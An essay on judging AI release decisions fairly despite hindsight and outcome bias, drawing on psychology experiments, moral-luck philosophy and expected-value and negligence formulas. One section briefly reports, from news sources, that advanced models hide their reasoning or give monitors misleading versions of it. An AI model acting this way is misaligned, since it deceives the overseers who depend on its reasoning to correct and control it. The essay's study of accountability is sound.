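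Much does not depend on this disagreement. For Otsuka, as for Nagel in cases of negligence, harm can increase blame only where there was already a fault. So if releasing now was a justified risk, the head of B is not to blame for the result. If it was a fault, the head of A committed it too. Hanna thinks that results can affect how culpable people are, but denies that they can make the difference between being culpable and being praiseworthy. Nagel's remarks about revolutionaries go further, but an ordinary defender of moral luck is no more justified than Zimmerman in calling one head reckless and the other bold.

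Both sides can also agree that the head of B has more to do than the head of A. The head of B should help the victims and investigate the causes, and would be wrong to leave that work to others on the ground that A's release was no more careful. Whether the harm multiplies the fault or adds nothing to it, the judge has to establish how serious the fault was from the decision both heads made before anyone knew which model was flawed, rather than from the harm.

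## Recovering what was known before the outcome

Whether or not harm can add to blame, a judge of A and B has to work out how the risk looked on the day of release. This is difficult for anyone who already knows about the disaster. After learning an outcome, people tend to overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand. A judge with this hindsight bias will think that B's risk must have looked much higher than 2%. People also tend to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the decider had exactly the same information. A judge with this outcome bias may accept the 2% and still think that the head of B made a worse decision than the head of A.

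### How knowing the result changes a judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes, and the students estimated how likely each had been. One group was told no outcome. Each of four other groups was told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of them. Fischhoff ran this test six times, with 80 to 100 students each time. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students who were told no outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For the Gurkha campaign, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and those who were told that the British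 had won gave them 57%.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. According to one sentence in the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who reads B's files after the disaster may likewise focus on the one email that mentioned the flaw.

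Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and reading an outcome still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome would answer, and reading an outcome raised their estimates of its probability by 8.7 points. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds on average, with a larger effect on outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If a judge's estimate of the odds of B's disaster only doubled, the 2% risk would look like almost 4%, which could be enough to make taking a borderline risk look negligent.

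FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear effect, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find one. The 10.8-point figure is therefore unsuitable as a standard correction. The tendency itself has better support, since later experiments on negligence found the same shift with quite different stories.

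People can show outcome bias without misjudging probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of other people's medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decider. Across five studies, when the result was good, they rated the thinking as better, rated the decider as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. The samples were small, with only 20 participants in the first experiment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 people and found an effect in the same direction. They compared separate groups of people, whereas the original experiment had compared each participant's own ratings.

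In a 1995 study that came closer to a courtroom setting, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants to judge a flood precaution in foresight and others to judge in hindsight whether failing to take it had been negligent. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) describes the result: the probability that people perceived after the event affected how culpable they thought the decision-maker was.

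In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery examined the steps from harm to blame in more detail, using a version of Nagel's case of the child and the bath. A mother leaves her two-year-old beside the tub for five minutes to answer the phone. In one story the boy drowns, and in the other she finds him unharmed. Of 95 people who read both stories, 87% blamed the two mothers equally. Among 196 people who read only one, those who read about the drowning blamed the mother more.

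A further experiment with 566 people, each of whom read one story, suggested why. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was safe. They thought that the unlucky mother *should* have believed an accident was likely, which is what makes someone negligent, but not that she had known or believed more about the danger. The harm seems to have made the risk look higher, and therefore the same conduct look more careless.

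Another of their cases looks much more like an AI release. A toymaker switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead, believes the problem is over and does not test the paint. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is clean. Among 254 people who each read one version, those who read about the deaths judged the toymaker more harshly. A judge who sees only B's disaster is in the same position as the people who read only about the deaths.

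### What reduces the effect

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that there will be no flood this year and spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

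The table gives the gap between judgements of the unlucky and the lucky farmer, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What people read or did | Gap in blame | Gap in deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending only | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Judged a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
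| Read both possible endings, then learned which was real | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first was the weakest remedy. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those for a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, estimating first did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence or blame. Reading both endings did, as did hearing from an expert, and with either remedy the difference in perceived negligence was no longer statistically detectable. Still, more than half of the people who had read the expert's figure then gave a probability above 5%.

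### Whether outcome-dependent blame is a mistake

Kneer and Skoczeń point out that a bias is a departure from some standard, and they use people's own considered judgement as the standard. If people thought that a flood made the earlier risk greater, they would give the unlucky farmer a higher probability than the lucky one when comparing the two. About four in five did not, if we ignore differences of up to five points, which are hard to avoid on a sliding scale. So by people's own considered judgement, the extra risk and negligence they see after a disaster are errors.

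Punishment is different, because even among people who compared the two farmers side by side, only 49% thought they deserved the same punishment. So many people who would punish the head of B more are not contradicting themselves. They may still be exaggerating the difference, since the gap in punishment was nearly twice as large among people who saw only one ending as among those who saw both.

The results for blame are harder to interpret. Most people who compared the farmers blamed them equally, but a minority did not, and some difference remained between separate groups even after the expert had fixed the risk at 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that different views of the risk cannot explain the remaining difference. It might be a further error, or it might reflect the view, which Otsuka defends, that someone who takes a wrongful risk is more to blame if harm follows. An experiment can show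 how many people hold that view, but not whether it is true. Most of these participants were also American online workers rather than investigators or judges. The experiments give a judge good reason to distrust blame that increases because the harm now seems more foreseeable than it was, but they do not refute someone who judges the foreseeable risk correctly and still thinks that harm increases blame.

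A result can also be legitimate evidence about the risk. Fischhoff imagines a judge who already knows of four wars exactly like the Gurkha campaign, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge can properly raise the estimate above 50%. Similarly, B's disaster might be some evidence that 2% was too low. But the two labs relied on equally reassuring evidence, so if the estimate was too low for B, it was too low for A as well. Neither head could have used the disaster as evidence before it happened. Kneer and Machery note that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the action. A regulator should therefore use B's disaster when setting rules for the next release, but not when deciding whether the last one was negligent.

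### Building the record

Fischhoff's students could not recover their earlier ignorance by trying, so a judge needs a procedure that depends as little as possible on effort. The judge first states precisely what was decided and when. "On 1 March, the head of B approved a public release instead of six more months of testing" can be assessed more fairly than "B released a dangerous model", which is vague and already includes the result. The file for that decision closes on 1 March. If users reported strange behaviour on 10 March and the lab did nothing, that was a second decision, with its own date and file.

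Next, the judge should record who knew each important fact, when they learned it and in what words, because different people in a lab know different things. An engineer may have seen an odd test result that never reached the head, or someone may have summarized "we could not rule this out" as "no problems found". The head of B is not at fault for failing to act on a report that never arrived, but might be at fault for not asking, or for having set up the lab so that bad news did not arrive. Rosebury's argument about the duty to inquire implies that the record should also include what each person could have found out with an effort that suited the stakes.

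As far as possible, the evidence should be forecasts, risk reports, written dissents and test results dated before the outcome. Later interviews are a poor substitute, even when everybody is honest. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A safety researcher at B may sincerely remember being sure that the model was flawed, when the message they sent at the time asked for another week to check.

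A disaster also changes which documents people look for. Investigators will search B's files for every mention of the flaw, while nobody searches A's. It helps to decide which kinds of documents to collect before opening the files, such as all risk reports and objections from the six months before release, and to collect the same kinds from A or from an earlier release that went well. If A's files contain just as many emails expressing concern, B's emails are weaker evidence of unusual carelessness.

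The same reasoning applies to warnings. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that his early work was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which described how hindsight had led people to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were hard to distinguish from noise before the attack. The relevant signals are easy to pick out after such an event, but beforehand they are mixed with many others that point elsewhere.

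Suppose that labs had already released 50 comparable models, and that reviewers had objected to the one that had a serious flaw. If they had objected to ten of the 50, one objection in ten would have preceded a disaster, and an objection to B's model would have been a strong reason to stop. If they had objected to all 50, another objection would have given the head of B no reason to think the risk was higher than the 2% that everyone already accepted. One disaster is too few to estimate either rate precisely, but the two cases show why a judge who has found one accurate warning still needs to know how many other warnings there were.

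A warning may have been sound even if no harm followed. When a warning correctly puts the risk of harm at 2%, no harm will follow 49 times out of 50. In other cases, no harm follows because somebody acted on the warning. So the judge should count these warnings without treating them as false alarms, and note what each one predicted, how likely its author thought the harm was, and what the lab did in response.

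Once the file is complete, the judge can write two summaries that are identical except for the last paragraph, where one ends in the disaster and the other in an uneventful release. This combines two of the methods that worked for Kneer and Skoczeń, comparing cases side by side and considering the other ending. If the head of B looks negligent in one summary and bold in the other, nothing in the shared text can support the difference, so the judge has to drop it or defend it openly as a claim about moral luck.

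Assessors who do not know the result are better still, because they do not have to ignore it. They are easy to find for an obscure decision. For a famous one, an investigator could remove names, mix the file with others that ended differently, and send them all to specialists in another country or field. The person who assembles the file must not select the documents that turned out to matter, or the selection will give the assessors hindsight. If the assessors can estimate the risk from the file, the judge can use their figure as Kneer and Skoczeń's participants used the expert's 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń advise choosing such experts carefully, because one number has so much influence on the verdict. An expert who has read about the disaster may also have hindsight bias, and the resulting figure would look like an objective measurement.

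Most organisations cannot do all of this for every decision. *Trust the process not the product* (2019), a research brief from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, describes a less demanding version. It advises people who review cases to consider what was known at the time of the decision before giving feedback, and to ask in detail how the person reached it.

### Writing the verdicts in advance

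While a decision is still open, nobody has to reconstruct what it was like not to know the result. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) made one such decision public by describing debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

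A judge writing a verdict now has to separate four decisions that the debate treats as one. A company could release its strongest model to everyone, give outsiders limited access, keep the model for its own staff, or stop training stronger ones. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports a recent example of limited access, in which OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in September but to restrict its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Keeping a model inside the company also carries risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already been behind serious incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. A judge should therefore write verdicts on withholding a model as well as on releasing it.

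Some of the record is already public. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, so the report was not necessarily an admission that Model 2 was too dangerous. Anthropic also said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in the report were followed. In the same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These statements help establish what was known in August, but a reassurance about the models of that month does little to justify releasing a stronger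 one in December.

The judge should also record the warnings made before the outcome, noting what each one predicted and by when. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that staff at several companies had gone public with grave concerns, some of them resigning in protest. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an insider who believed that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as intended. The September article has many sources, but it does not give the proportion of employees who share their fears, and people who disagree may have had less reason to talk to a reporter. Someone inside the companies could find out by asking all the relevant staff for a written estimate of the risk before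 the decision.

Suppose the head of one of these companies has to choose. The judge can draft the following verdicts today, before knowing which row and column will apply.

| What the head decides, and on what record | If no serious harm follows | If serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model after tests that could have caught hidden reasoning, with written answers to the staff who objected and a low estimated risk | Took a justified risk | Took the same justified risk; must help the victims and find the cause, but was not reckless |
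| Releases the model with the objections unanswered and no credible estimate of the risk | Was reckless, and lucky | Was equally reckless; must also repair the harm |
| Keeps the model for staff use, with the same objections unanswered and no stronger controls | Took an unjustified risk out of public view, and was lucky | Took the same unjustified risk; withholding the model from the public is no defence |

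These entries assume that harm does not add to blame. A judge who agrees with Otsuka can add blame in the right-hand column of the second and third rows, but should say now how much. A judge who applies the counterfactual standard may need different verdicts for different outcomes, and can list in advance the facts that would decide between them. In each case the judge can state the verdict beforehand, as Nagel requires.

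A draft is not enough if the judge feels free to start again after a disaster. The people who estimated the chance of a flood before reading the ending were free to give a new estimate afterwards, and that remedy worked poorly. The judge should therefore write in the draft what could change it. If the company had concealed a risk report written before the decision, that would be a good reason to move a case from the first row to the second, but the number of victims would not be.

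The judge should also set a date for examining the file, perhaps a year after the decision, and keep to it whatever happens. Lawyers and journalists will examine the company's records after a disaster anyway, but after a quiet year, probably nobody else will ask whether the head answered the objections.

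## Judging by the expected effects of the decision

Once the file on a decision is complete, the judge can apply the expected-effects standard and ask whether the decision was a good bet. Call the choice a, the alternative a′, the value of whatever follows Y, and the evidence that the lab had or could have had e. The decision was worse than the alternative if

E[Y | do(a), e] < E[Y | do(a′), e]

E stands for the expected value, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A judge who leaves out the term do(a) can reach the opposite verdict.

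### Setting a choice and observing one

The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on the others. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) defines an intervention as replacing the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. So do(release) means supposing that the lab releases the model, whatever it would otherwise have done, and working out what follows. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | release) is the probability we should give Y on learning that a lab has chosen to release. It can differ widely from the probability of Y under do(release), because labs don't decide at random whether to release.

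Suppose that labs have trained 200 models. Early tests were reassuring for 100 of them, of which 1% have a serious flaw, and worrying for the other 100, of which 20% do. The labs release the reassuring models at once and hold the worrying ones for six more months of testing, which catches 90% of the flaws. On average, one of the models released at once causes a disaster. Of the 100 held back, 20 have a flaw, the tests catch 18, and the other two cause disasters.

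Waiting cuts the risk of every model by nine tenths, but someone who saw only this record would conclude that it doubles the risk, from 1% to 2%. If the labs had released all 200 models immediately, we would expect 21 disasters, and if they had held all 200, about two. Immediate releases led to fewer disasters because labs immediately release the models they already believe to be safe. Comparing only models with equally reassuring tests removes the error, which is one reason for including e in the formula.

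The same distinction matters to the person deciding. An outsider who hears that a careful lab has released a model has some reason to think the model is sound, but signing the release gives the head of that lab no such reason.

### The two labs

The heads of A and B had the same evidence, so one calculation covers both:

releasing now: 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10

waiting: 6 − 0.002 × 1,000 = 4

Releasing now was worse by 14 units. A's release turned out to be worth 10 and B's −990, but neither figure appears in the calculation. Under this standard, both heads made the same bad decision, and the head of A was lucky that it turned out well.

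A choice can be very likely to turn out best and still be a bad bet, if the unlikely failure is bad enough. The head of A might say that releasing now was very probably the right call, but this is a poor defence even though it is true. There was a 98% chance that the model was sound, and releasing a sound model now was 4 units better than waiting.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson made this point with a more extreme case. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it completely. One of two other drugs will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She clearly ought to prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it is not actually the best option, since one of the others would cure him.

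Michael Zimmerman, who also defends equal blame for lucky and unlucky agents, put numbers on a version of the case, which Smith (2011) sets out in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*. A partial cure is worth 40, a complete cure 50 and death −100. The safe drug is therefore worth 40, while each of the others is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

Zimmerman concludes that people ought to choose the option with the best prospects on the evidence available to them. He calls this the Prospective View and contrasts it with the Objective View, that they ought to do what is in fact best, and the Subjective View, that they ought to do what they believe is best. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) rejects the Subjective View partly because it would make any act right, however vile, if the agent believed it was best, and because it would make conscientious inquiry pointless.

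He also describes a lucky gamble much like A's. A doctor driving to a patient who needs help can take a road that takes 30 minutes or one of two others, one taking 25 minutes and the other two hours. The doctor doesn't know which of these two is faster, tosses a coin to choose between them, and happens to take the fast one. Zimmerman thinks that the patient would be glad of the prompt treatment but could reasonably be very angry if he learned about the coin, and would be right to think that the doctor had wronged him. If so, the people whom A exposed to a 2% risk have a complaint against A even though nothing happened to them.

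Derek Parfit preferred to keep several senses of "wrong", and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. The table applies these senses to the labs, supposing that both heads sincerely but unreasonably believed the risk was only 0.2%, a level at which releasing now would have been the better bet.

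| Sense of "wrong" | Head of A | Head of B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Not wrong, since the model was sound | Wrong, if the extra tests would have caught the flaw |
| Evidence-relative | Wrong | Wrong |
| Belief-relative | Not wrong | Not wrong |

People who disagree about the two heads may be using different rows. The expected-effects standard uses the evidence-relative row. The fact-relative verdict on B depends on what would have happened in this one case if B had waited, and there may not always be a definite fact about that. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek argues for a similar reason that theories which judge acts by their actual consequences have highly dubious foundations.

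### The objectivist reply

Peter Graham defends objectivism, the view that wrongness depends only on how the world is, not on how it looks to the agent. In a case from Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Chen turns on a light to help Gomez find her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that the switch is harmless, but it sets off a bomb that kills twenty people. Many readers feel that Chen did nothing wrong. An objectivist can say that she acted wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. On this view, Chen would even have been blameworthy for refusing to help, although refusing would have been right.

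Jackson's case looks harder for Graham, because Jill ought to prescribe a drug even though she knows that doing so is objectively wrong. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, reports Graham's answer that a conscientious person tries to minimise the expected seriousness of any wrong, not just to avoid acting wrongly. Prescribing the safe drug is certain to be slightly wrong, while prescribing either of the others has a 50% chance of being horribly wrong. Hurka notes an objection that this rule gives poor results where people have permissions, as in self-defence or acts beyond the call of duty, so it needs supplementing.

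Critics also complain that an objective theory can't guide anyone who lacks the facts. Graham replies that people can combine the theory with a reasonable method for deciding under uncertainty. People need at least deductive reasoning to reach a decision from any moral theory, so he sees no reason to forbid them from using such a method too.

An objectivist can therefore make the same calculation as Zimmerman. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post replying to Graham, suggests that there may be little left to argue about, because conscientious people ultimately care about something objective but properly decide what to do by their evidence. This seems right for a judge deciding how much to blame each head, since Graham's distinction between wrongness and blame allows the head of A to be as blameworthy as the head of B, even though A's release turned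 out well. The dispute still affects what each head should admit. On Zimmerman's view, both wronged the people they put at risk, whereas on Graham's the head of A may be able to say truthfully that the release was not wrong, though not that it was blameless.

### From a bad bet to a degree of blame

The calculation so far shows which option was worse, but not how much blame anyone deserves for a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a formula for that. Let φ be the bad outcome. They start with how much likelier the choice a made it than the alternative a′ would have done:

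δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative was costly. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. If c is the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The judge chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs. If N is large, cost is hardly an excuse. When there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value calculated for any of them.

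For the labs, δ is 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018. Waiting would have reduced the benefit by 4 units. If N is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.018 × 6/10 = 0.0108. If N is 100, it is 0.018 × 96/100, or about 0.0173. In both cases, the two heads are equally blameworthy, because the figure depends on probabilities before the release. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causing the outcome as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, and only B's release caused it.

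The formula does not account for how bad φ is, so a judge should not read these small figures as "about 1% to blame". It would give the same figures if the flaw merely made the model misspell names. The formula is useful for comparing people's blame for the same outcome, but a judge comparing a risk of disaster with a risk of inconvenience must consider the size of the harm separately.

A well-known legal test does this. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard to look after it, proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it might prevent. An owner is negligent if

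B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking adequate precautions, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. For the labs, the burden of waiting is 4 units. Waiting lowers the probability of disaster by 0.018, and the loss is 1,000, so it prevents an expected 18 units of harm. Since 4 is less than 18, releasing now was negligent. The margin, 14 units, is exactly the difference between the two expected values.

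The tests agree only if P is the reduction in risk that the precaution would have achieved. If P is the whole risk, an imperfect precaution looks more worthwhile than it is. Suppose the chance of a flaw were 0.42%. The whole expected harm would be 4.2 units, which is more than the burden of waiting. But the extra tests would prevent only 90% of that harm, or 3.78 units, which is less than the burden, so waiting would not be worthwhile.

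### Whose probability counts

All these results depend on the 2% figure, which no real judge will have as an agreed fact. Changing it can completely change the verdict. If never releasing the model counts as 0, the expected values are as follows.

| Chance of a flaw | Release now | Wait six months | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 2% | −10 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | −190 | −14 | 0 |

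At 0.2%, releasing now is the best choice by 2.2 units, and the head of B was simply unlucky. At 20%, releasing now is 176 units worse than waiting, which is itself worse than abandoning the model.

The head's own sincere estimate can't settle the matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug because he was too lazy to read its warnings. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had after reading the literature. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply a similar rule to AI developers, holding them responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo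 and Danks admit that "reasonably" is hard to define precisely, but think it clear enough that almost any civilian AI system could be used in armed conflict.

Zimmerman also considers evidence that people could have obtained earlier. Even if the doctor on the road should have found out about the roadworks before leaving, the doctor ought to take the 30-minute road at the fork, because that is the best choice on the evidence then available. A lab that neglected its tests in January and released in March may likewise have made two decisions that should be judged separately, since the release could be the best option left in March even if the neglect in January was inexcusable.

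This rules out wishful estimates, but well-informed people still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%, and individual estimates differed far more. A judge cannot put either figure straight into the formula, because both cover everything that anyone might do with AI by 2100, and the formula needs the difference that one release would make.

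The labs' public statements of August 2026 have a different limitation: they omit the probabilities a judge would need. OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" rating for Astra, which was a reason for caution but is consistent with a 0.2% chance as well as a 20% one. Anthropic gave an assurance that its models would not require a pause, which is a conclusion about what to do and doesn't include the probabilities behind it.

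Fortunately the judge rarely needs an exact figure. In the example, waiting beats releasing now whenever the chance of a flaw is above

4 / (0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 0.44%

The 4 is the loss from waiting, and the 0.9 is the share of flaws that the tests would catch. So the judge only has to decide whether the evidence pointed to a risk above or below 0.44%. Suppose two experts who seem equally reliable say 0.2% and 20%. The average of their estimates is 10.1%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 2%, both well above 0.44%. Even a judge who gives the optimist 98% of the weight gets an average of about 0.6%, and should conclude that the lab ought to have waited.

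This makes it hard for a lab to excuse itself by pointing out that experts disagreed. It also gives a lot of influence to anyone with a large estimate, so the judge has to check the evidence and forecasting record behind each one. Estimates of the benefits should get the same scrutiny. If a six-month delay would have lost 20 units of benefit rather than 4, perhaps because the model would have sped up medical research, the line would rise to about 2.2%, and releasing at 2% would have been barely justified. Larger harms lower the line. For a harm of 100,000 units and a delay that loses 4, it would be 0.0044%, and hardly anyone's estimate of the risk would be low enough to justify releasing now.

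Smith challenges Zimmerman's argument with a case in which the evidence supports no probabilities. Harry, a doctor, has a patient with a tremor. If he does nothing, at worst she may lose the use of her right foot, while either of two treatments could cause her to lose the use of a hand. Harry can't estimate the chances, but a senior colleague reliably tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor might still do nothing, because losing a hand would be so much worse. If Jill's choice of the safe drug refutes the Objective View, then Harry's choice refutes the Prospective View by the same reasoning.

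Harry follows the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Smith concludes that arguments of this form cannot establish any single account of obligation. They do not establish minimax either, since someone with even less information could need yet another rule. This is a good objection to Zimmerman's claim to have found the only sense of "ought" that matters, but it does not show that judges should ignore probabilities when they have them.

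Minimax has strange implications for the labs. If the model is flawed, releasing now is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990. The worst result of waiting is that the tests miss the flaw, which is worth 6 − 1,000 = −994. A lab following minimax would therefore release now rather than wait, because the rule takes no account of how much less likely the disaster would be after the tests. If the lab could also choose never to release, it would have to choose that, however small the risk. When a lab had no usable estimate, a judge would do better to ask whether it could have obtained one before it had to decide, and to treat the failure to try as a decision in its own right.

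### Which alternatives count

A lab can also make a decision look better by comparing it with a bad alternative. At a 20% risk, a lab head who waited six months and then released could claim credit for avoiding an option 176 units worse, even though never releasing would have been better than either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by comparing an action with everything else the agent could have done.

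A judge who compares only full release with waiting would miss the options in between. Suppose that, at the original 2% risk, the lab could have released the model to a small group of trusted testers. If this limited release was worth 7 units and exposed people to only a tenth of the harm, its expected value was 7 − 0.02 × 100 = 5, slightly better than waiting.

The list should not include options that nobody knew how to take. Neither head could "release the model if it is sound" on purpose, so hindsight does not justify saying that A should have released and B should have waited. For this reason, Zimmerman restricts direct obligations to what a person can do intentionally. Jill could give John the drug that in fact cures him, but she did not know how to cure him completely, so she could not do so intentionally.

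Rival labs make the comparison harder, because an intervention on one lab's choice leaves the others free to react as they normally would. Suppose the possible flaw lies in a method that every lab uses. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that, if B waits, a rival will release a model with the same flaw and cause the same harm. Waiting now lowers the chance of disaster only from 2% to 1.82%, and is worth

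6 − 0.0182 × 1,000 = −12.2

Releasing now is still worth −10, so it has become the better choice. The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway can therefore reverse the verdict, if it is true. But the rival's head can make the same calculation about B. Both may then release and be judged favourably, although the danger would have been far smaller if both had waited.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in the case of fishermen who together exhaust a stock of fish. If each has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, one person's restraint would hardly change the outcome, so the formula assigns each of them very little blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this "somewhat disconcerting" and propose also assessing the fishermen as a single agent. The group could have saved the stock, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. The two authors leave partly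 open how to divide that blame among the members.

If each assassin in a case like Bernstein's *Victim* is certain that the other's shot would kill the man anyway, neither is individually responsible under a test based on raising the probability of death. Beckers objects to this result and adds a condition: people are also responsible if they could have made it less likely that they themselves would cause the harm, without making the harm more likely overall, and did not do so. Under this rule, a lab can't clear itself by showing that a rival was certain to cause the same disaster. Beckers regards responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame, so a judge could still count the pressure from rivals as mitigation.

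A judge who hears this excuse should therefore ask what evidence there was for the 90%. A private assumption that rivals are reckless is not enough, particularly if nobody at the lab tried to contact them. The judge should also give a separate verdict on the labs as a group, counting an agreement to wait as one of their alternatives if it was realistically available.

### People who never accepted the risk

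Expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. At a 0.2% risk, releasing now was 2.2 units better than waiting. Suppose that the benefits of an earlier release go entirely to the lab and its customers, who gain 4 units, while any harm would fall on other people. Releasing now raises the chance of disaster by 0.18 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 1.8 units for those other people. The total is still positive, but they get nothing in return for the added risk, and nobody asked them whether they accepted it.

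How far the benefits excuse such a risk depends partly on what kind of duty the lab owed the people it put at risk. Hurka compares two ways of measuring how serious a wrong is. The first is by the gap in strength between the duty a person broke and any duty the same act fulfilled. This works well for duties to do good, since someone who saves six people from drowning but could have saved ten has done much less wrong than someone who saves nobody. The second is by the strength of the broken duty alone, which Hurka finds more plausible for some duties not to harm. If a doctor kills one person and uses the organs to save five, the killing is hardly less serious. The benefits of an early release therefore count fully in the lab's favour if exposing people to danger without their consent is like failing to save everyone, but much less if it is more like using one person for the sake of others.

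Neither comparison fits exactly. The head of a lab who takes a 0.2% risk does not intend anyone's death and will probably cause none. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving, since no driver asks every pedestrian for permission. People generally tolerate ordinary traffic because they also benefit from roads and impose similar risks on each other. To see whether the release has a comparable justification, the judge can ask whether the people at risk share in the benefits, whether the lab told them about the danger, and whether it set aside money to compensate them.

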